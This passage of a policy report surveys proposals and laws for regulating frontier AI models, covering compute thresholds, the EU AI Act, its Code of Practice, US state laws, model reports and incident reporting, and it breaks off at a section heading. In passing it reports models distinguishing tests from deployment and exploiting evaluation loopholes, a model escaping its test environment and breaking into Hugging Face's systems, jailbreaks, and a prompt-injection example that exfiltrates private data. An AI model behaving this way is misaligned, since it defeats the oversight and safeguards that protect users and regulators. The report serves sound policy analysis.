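# International regulation of the largest AI models: independent evaluation, documentation, security and controlled access

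## What international rules for the largest AI models would require

International regulation of the largest AI models would require countries to apply common rules to the companies that build them. A company would have to document each new model, let outside experts test it before release, protect it against theft, and control who may use its most dangerous abilities. So far these are proposals. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a short statement supporting several of them at the United Nations in New York. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, had 22 signatories at its launch. They were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including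 Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The signers want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and they want qualified evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and on evaluation they trust. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification (checks that companies and governments do what they have promised), and convene states when models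 reach certain levels of dangerous ability, known as capability thresholds.

Much of the statement is vague. Testing can hardly be mandatory if only the companies write the protocols. Some government has to pass a law, and the signers did not promise one. They also did not define what access would be sufficient. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signers. Støre compared the future institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN currently has a far more modest body, a panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly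 established in 2025 to assess evidence and that has no power to regulate, according to UN India's *AI explained*.

The signers justified acting now on the grounds that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited software vulnerabilities and broken into real-world systems. They named no case, but the Hugging Face incident, in which a model under test escaped its environment, fits this description. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, mentions the incident as proof that the safety concerns are real.

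### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise a contract. Definitions of the frontier vary. Governments at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England included general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrow systems that could cause harm, in wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model by its potential danger, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, because their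 harm is foreseeable and more targeted law can deal with it. Since the definition covers models that only might be dangerous, a regulator would have to act before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into law.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without asking the developer, and can retrain it to drop its restrictions. During training, the developer feeds the model text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations such as additions and multiplications. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could begin with models whose training took more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations,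 which in 2023 was perhaps more than any model had used. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do.

Those restrictions are among the safeguards, the measures that prevent misuse or harm. Some are part of the model itself, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others operate around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and staff or software that monitor accounts for suspicious use. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A growing number of governments have their own bodies to run evaluations, which this report calls national AI institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

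### Why these models would get rules of their own

Most existing or proposed AI regulation applies to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft argued that this approach misses part of the danger from frontier models, for three reasons.

Capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but some skills have appeared quite suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the case for testing does not depend on them, because a model's abilities also grow after release. Customers retrain it on specialised data, connect it to search engines and other tools, or find better ways of prompting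 it. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, markedly improved its answers. A general model can also attempt so many tasks that no one can test them all. Another concern is that models might behave differently in a test than in use. This was at first mostly a worry about the future, but in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 independent experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This strengthens the case for outside testing, but it also makes the test results less reliable.

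A model is also hard to make safe once the public has it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that defeat the training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a line in an email that leads an AI assistant to send its owner's private data to a stranger. Developers cannot solve the problem by blocking every harmful request, because the same request often serves good and bad ends. A propagandist may ask for much the same text as a company that needs advertising copy, and the developer cannot see which of them is asking. Three years on, safeguards have improved but people can still get around them, and models whose weights are public are especially exposed, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

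Models can also spread quickly, because developers publish the weights, rivals reproduce the result, or someone steals the weights, possibly before release. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build one. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of models spreading. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied for it access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. A Stanford team then spent under $600 to train LLaMA to behave more like ChatGPT, about three months after ChatGPT came out. OpenFold, an open copy of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, took about two years. Anderljung and colleagues warned that these examples are not necessarily typical and that some of the copying was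 benign or useful. Open models also let academics study AI and hold its makers to account.

Together, the three problems make it crucial when rules apply. If a developer releases a model's weights and someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, no regulator can recall the copies. This is the main argument for rules that apply during development and before release. It is strong for models whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers, where the company can still add filters or switch off access. Theft of the weights would remove that difference. The authors admitted that such rules could stifle innovation. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, so their employees have a possible conflict of interest when they help argue for the rules.

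### Why national rules may not suffice

None of this yet shows that the rules must be international. Cooperation between states is slow and expensive. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that many issues do not need it, and uses four factors to identify those that do.

Harm that crosses borders is the most familiar of the four. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, the hospitals may be in a country that had no say in the model's release. The government that did have a say suffers only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to be strict. Economists call this an externality. In 2023, the British government described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*.

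Firms may also move to wherever the rules are lightest, which the paper calls regulatory arbitrage. Even the threat of moving can persuade a government to weaken its law. Frontier developers depend on enormous data centres and scarce staff, so it is uncertain how many would leave. Their customers can switch much faster. The Brussels Times reported that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to about 30% within a year, while cheap Chinese models filled the market for less advanced models. That shift was due to price and had little to do with regulation, but a national rule that made models more expensive or delayed their release would push customers in the same direction.

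Governments also differ in what they can check. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and a developer willing to cooperate. Most states have none of these, so they have to rely on what the company or another government tells them. The Call therefore includes a demand for trusted evaluation in all regions. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly the same week that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, as The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

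The last factor is compatibility, or interoperability. A developer that sells in thirty countries could face thirty procedures, some of them contradictory. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* describes a healthcare algorithm that meets the European Union's data rules but may break laws in some US states and needs a security review before export to China. It also cites an estimate by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that compatible frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. That range is wide and covers AI services in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. For frontier models, the stronger argument for compatibility is scientific, because nobody can compare results if each institute runs its own version of a test.

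The four factors favour somewhat different arrangements. Cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage are reasons for a binding minimum that no important country undercuts. The shortage of testers is a reason to share staff and findings, which a small group of willing states can start doing immediately. Uniform rules would be enough for compatibility, even if they were weak.

Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from internationalisation in five:

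- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out the data centres on which others train models
- content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a text or image came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The paper found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, which worked on the paper, concluded in its summary that these four should be handled nationally or need less internationalisation. The Call for Control explicitly covers evaluations and incident reporting, and its common standards and safety protocols would presumably include risk management. It leaves out compute providers, although they are well placed to notice very large undeclared training runs.

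Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so two national laws could in principle reach almost all of them. This would deal with much of the problem if both countries passed strict laws and kept them. Without international rules, however, other countries would still depend on tests they had not seen, under laws that either government could repeal.

### Where the proposals come from

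The Call repeats much of what governments agreed in 2023. On 1 November that year, the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. The next day a smaller group also agreed a plan for testing. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* describes tests before and after deployment, with a role for governments, especially where national security is at stake. Governments would share results with other countries "where relevant" and work towards common standards "in due course". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that they should not "mark their own homework". Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same summit.

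Ten countries and the EU joined the testing plan, as did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Pinsent Masons. China signed only the declaration. The plan was voluntary and had no way to deal with a company that declined to hand over a model or a government that did not share its findings.

In the summer of 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that international institutions may play an important part in ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. The paper became a starting point for later institutional designs. Practice has moved more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such measures remain voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write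 them into law. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the Élysée published in November 2026, also consists of voluntary promises.

### One model's path through the regime

No government runs this whole procedure today, but the proposals fit together roughly as follows. A developer notifies the regulator when it plans a training run large enough, or expects abilities advanced enough, to bring the model under the rules. Its staff start a model report, where they record the tests they run, the risks they find, the safeguards they build and their reasons for thinking release acceptable. They give outside evaluators access, if necessary to a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The evaluators look for the model's most dangerous abilities. They check whether it can help a novice make a weapon, break into a computer network or escape its developer's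 control, and they attack the safeguards planned for the public version. Throughout, the developer must protect the weights from theft and keep the model inside its test environment. After the tests, the developer, or a regulator where the law gives it final authority, decides whether to release the model to everyone, only to approved customers, or for now to nobody. Governments abroad receive the findings, and those that trust the evaluators accept the assessment instead of requiring a second round of tests.

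## Which models and companies the rules would cover

A developer has to know whether the rules apply to it before it can notify anyone. Legislators can base coverage on the computing power used to build a model, on what the model can do, or on the size of the company that built it. Existing laws mix these approaches, and a model can be covered in one place but not in another.

### Training compute

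The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation of training compute for large language models:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (another name for the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction, which gives the factor of 6. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

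6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The Austrian regulator RTR also puts the model at about this figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A developer can instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached.

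Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend largely on how many operations are used to train its model. Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or that turns text into images or video, as general-purpose, and its developer must provide basic documentation. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. The developer has to estimate the total before the main training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the higher threshold. It may contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that good safeguards make it harmless. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

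California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold but would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to reach the American one. In New York, every developer of a model above the threshold has some transparency duties, and those with revenue of $500 million or more in the previous year have additional ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York took the revenue test from California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

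The European threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission has the power to change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. An amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 delayed other parts of the law but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

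Outsiders cannot easily tell how many models are above either threshold. The research group Epoch AI listed three above 10<sup>26</sup> in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS inferred that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, but this is probably wrong. Developers of closed models seldom publish their compute, and the three models listed above 10<sup>26</sup> all date from 2025, so the count is better read as a minimum.

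### Where compute fails

Training compute was a good guide to a model's ability while developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws that use compute to judge ability would become less effective as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

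One such method is reasoning at the time of use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, and that extra computing is not part of its training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judged that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a Californian bill with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that the governor vetoed in the month o1 was released.

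Two models trained with the same total compute may differ a lot in ability because of post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. The Commission counts post-training in that total, together with the computing a developer uses to generate private training data. But newer post-training methods can add more ability per operation than pretraining does, and post-training's share of the training budget has grown. It was roughly 1% when legislators first proposed compute thresholds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that industry observers put it at 10 to 20% by mid-2025.

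In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one. The guidelines also treat whatever a developer does after the main training run as work on the same model, so a company's own distilled versions may share the original's status, though a rival's distilled copy probably would not. New York's legislators at first included distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but later dropped the clause. CSIS suspects they realised that some other technique, not covered by the clause, could also produce small, powerful models.

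A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, and regulators spend scarce time on models well behind the frontier. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

Even how to count the computing used to develop a model is contentious. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing for all 100, but it does not count failed experiments whose results the developer discards. It accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that companies would exploit such details and that regulators would respond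 with audits that do little for safety.

### Measured capability

Since the rules are about dangerous abilities, it would be more direct to regulate whichever models have them. On paper, the AI Act comes close to this. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

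But designation tends to come late. The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and by then the model may have been public for months. Someone also has to notice the model, and Caputo pointed out that the Act does not make clear which models anyone should test to find the dangerous ones. Caputo also expected the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

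Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further objections to using capability as the trigger for regulation. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and these properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers also have a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under regulation. This incentive is a serious problem when capability is the only trigger, but it is much weaker when a compute threshold already requires developers to test their models. A capability threshold can then decide which models need stricter treatment, although developers would still gain from testing badly.

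### The developer itself

Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate the company instead. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They think five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They base their approach on banking. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas it approves medicines one by one because a pill usually does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. They argue that frontier AI changes too quickly to be approved one product at a time.

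Much of the case for placing duties on companies concerns risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the developer's security systems. A company could run hundreds of small models as a single system, each far below any compute threshold. A capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Duties on the company can address all of these risks. The regulator would also not have to decide when an update counts as a new model, because the developer would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision.

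Companies could try to stay under $1 billion by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few companies. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many developers far below the spending line could release something that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate these developers, but they maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules.

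Spending is also hard to use as an international measure. Governments would have to inspect the accounts of foreign companies, and a billion dollars buys more research where engineers earn less. The revenue test in state law is easier to check, but a laboratory that has raised billions and sells nothing would escape the heavier duties. California and New York have in effect adopted a hybrid, in which a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations brings the company under the law and revenue determines how heavy its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a related mix, in which a model triggers duties that cover the whole company. This would be a sensible intermediate step.

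### How the lines compare

| Line | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of very large models, before training starts | Small models that gain their ability from distillation, post-training or long reasoning | Train a smaller model and rely on those methods, or choose favourable estimates |
| Measured capability | Any model that shows the ability in a test, whatever its size | Models that nobody has tested well | Test little or badly |
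| Revenue | Established companies with products to sell | Rich laboratories without sales, and state laboratories | Move the work to a separate company, if the law ignores common ownership |
| Research spending | The few companies that pay for frontier research | Cheaper developers that follow behind | Split or relabel the spending |

A threshold based on training compute remains the best way to bring a model under the rules early, because no other threshold gives a regulator notice before training begins. It works poorly alone, so a regulator also needs the power to add models below it and enough expert staff to use that power in time. Duties on security and internal use make more sense for the company as a whole than for individual models. For an international regime, agreeing on one threshold may matter more than finding the ideal one. If Europe assesses a model of Llama's size and American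 states do not, the American side has no assessment of its own to offer in return.

### Models with open weights

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Publishing the weights of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B therefore does not exempt it from those duties. Models released before August 2025 have a transitional period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

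As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Retraining a model to stop it refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The original developer is therefore usually the only party with duties, and it has to consider tampering before release.

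### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, and some models are never released. The AI Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or prototyping before that point. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps run a commercial chatbot might qualify, but it is much less clear whether a model that only does AI research would.

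This gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later found that a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role. The EU's AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment and whether it affected the EU, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That request does not establish that the Act covers models used only internally. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and that wording does not seem to require a public release. Davis Wright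 Tremaine describes the scope more narrowly, as developers who make their models available in New York. Regulating the company instead of the model would largely avoid disputes over unreleased models.

### Developers outside the participating countries

A government can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for access to its market. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and normally requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month, it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Arab 48 reported that some of them were Chinese.

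A developer can also decline to enter the market. If it clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for European customers, the Commission holds that company responsible as the model's provider. That company may know little about how the developer trained the model, so its documentation and risk assessment are likely to be worse. A developer that releases open weights may not need European customers, and people in Europe can download the model whatever its licence says. Participating countries cannot use fines or market bans to pressure a foreign developer that wants nothing from their markets.

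## What developers would have to document and report

Once a model falls under the rules, most of what a regulator knows about it comes from the developer's own paperwork. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, specifies that paperwork in the most detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for developers of any general-purpose model. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments only for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to adopt a safety framework; identify, analyse and judge each model's risks; put safeguards and security in place; write a model report; name the people responsible; report serious incidents; and keep records.

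Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

### Before training

Documentation begins with a notice to the regulator. In the EU, the developer notifies the Commission that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the public does not see the notice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed expanding such notices in stages. At first, a developer would only have to announce a large training run. Later, it would have to argue that the run was acceptably safe, with evidence about the abilities and risks it expected, its security, and its plans for testing. Eventually, a regulator might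 have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

Belfield thinks the assessment would add little work, because companies plan such expensive runs carefully anyway. This is plausible if developers only have to notify the regulator. Requiring approval would be more demanding, because a delay could leave costly chips idle and the regulator would have to judge abilities that nobody can measure yet.

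A model registry would record the same types of basic information about every frontier model in one government database. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each entry include the model's size, training compute, the amount and origin of its training data, an outline of its architecture, security measures and test results. Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The government would keep the data largely confidential and fine companies that failed to register. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register.

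The proposed AI registry borrows from other industries. In the EU, for example, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year have to register it and supply safety data. The AI registry would not license models, so a developer could register a dangerous model and release it the same day. It would also not cover models that a company uses internally before deployment, or never deploys. The nearest European equivalent is the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish.

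### The safety framework

A safety framework describes how a developer handles risk across all its models. Under the Code, the developer defines risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each one. It also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and when during development its staff will run quick tests. To give the regulator some warning, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release.

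The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text of the framework within five business days. The public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California goes further by requiring large developers to publish the framework itself, although they may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security.

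CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills and the Code's safety chapter. All nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. They differed more on which harms count. The current state bills set high thresholds for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

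In each case, the company largely writes its own standards and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The Code allows such changes but requires a log of what changed and why. At least once a year, signatories must also review whether their frameworks are still adequate and whether they have followed them, and record any breaches.

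### The model report

The framework is general, so the developer also needs a report on the particular model. Samwald and colleagues require it to cover:

- how the developer built the model, what the model can do and how it is supposed to behave
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make that reasoning fail
- all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test
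- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the safeguards and security measures, including the limitations of the safeguards
- reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

Requiring random examples stops a developer from picking only its best transcripts and lets officials see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test software broke.

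The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends, without delay, an interim report with its reasons for release. The Code therefore does not give the Office a chance to approve the model before release, and millions of people may already be using the model when officials read the evidence.

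The developer publishes a summary, but can remove commercial secrets and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the developer gives separate technical documentation to businesses that build products on the model, and to the AI Office on request.

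### Safety cases

The part of the model report that justifies the release is close to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on, which a list of test scores would not show. Belfield notes that nuclear power plants need a safety case before anyone can build or operate them.

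Anthropic organised part of its August report this way. That part dealt with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim was that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general without the company knowing. Anthropic offered four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training these models received, and the results of its alignment tests.

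Each of these kinds of evidence alone led Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they do not all share the same flaw. The alignment tests are probably the weakest evidence, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until it is over. Earlier models could have done the same, which would weaken the first kind of evidence too. Anthropic listed as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

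### After release

A developer that signs the Code must update the model report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. The cause could be further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also send the AI Office an update on its most capable models every six months. A model is exempt from this if its abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer.

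Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

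A developer must report harm if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. In the first report, the developer describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response. It then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Commission published a template for them in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

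California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrower than Europe's. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law, but the office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours. A short deadline helps officials warn other possible victims, though developers will often have little more than a suspicion to report at first.

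After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission could not yet impose fines, and the Act may not cover models used only internally.

### Which duties are in force

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | G7 Hiroshima framework |
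|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; Code voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Main documents | Safety framework and model report | Published framework and a public report on each new model | Modelled largely on California's | Answers to a questionnaire about the company |
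| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | No deadline |
| Enforcement | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general | None |

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the answers. Companies describe how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The common format makes it easier to compare companies in different countries, which the other three systems do not try to do. But the answers are about general practice and the OECD does not verify them, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether a particular model was safe.

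The AI Office has the strongest powers of the bodies in the table. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests, in two sets, on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Its recipients, which the Commission did not name, included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Recipients can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

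The Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know when a model report leaves something out. The Office has limited capacity to find such omissions itself. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### How much developers disclose

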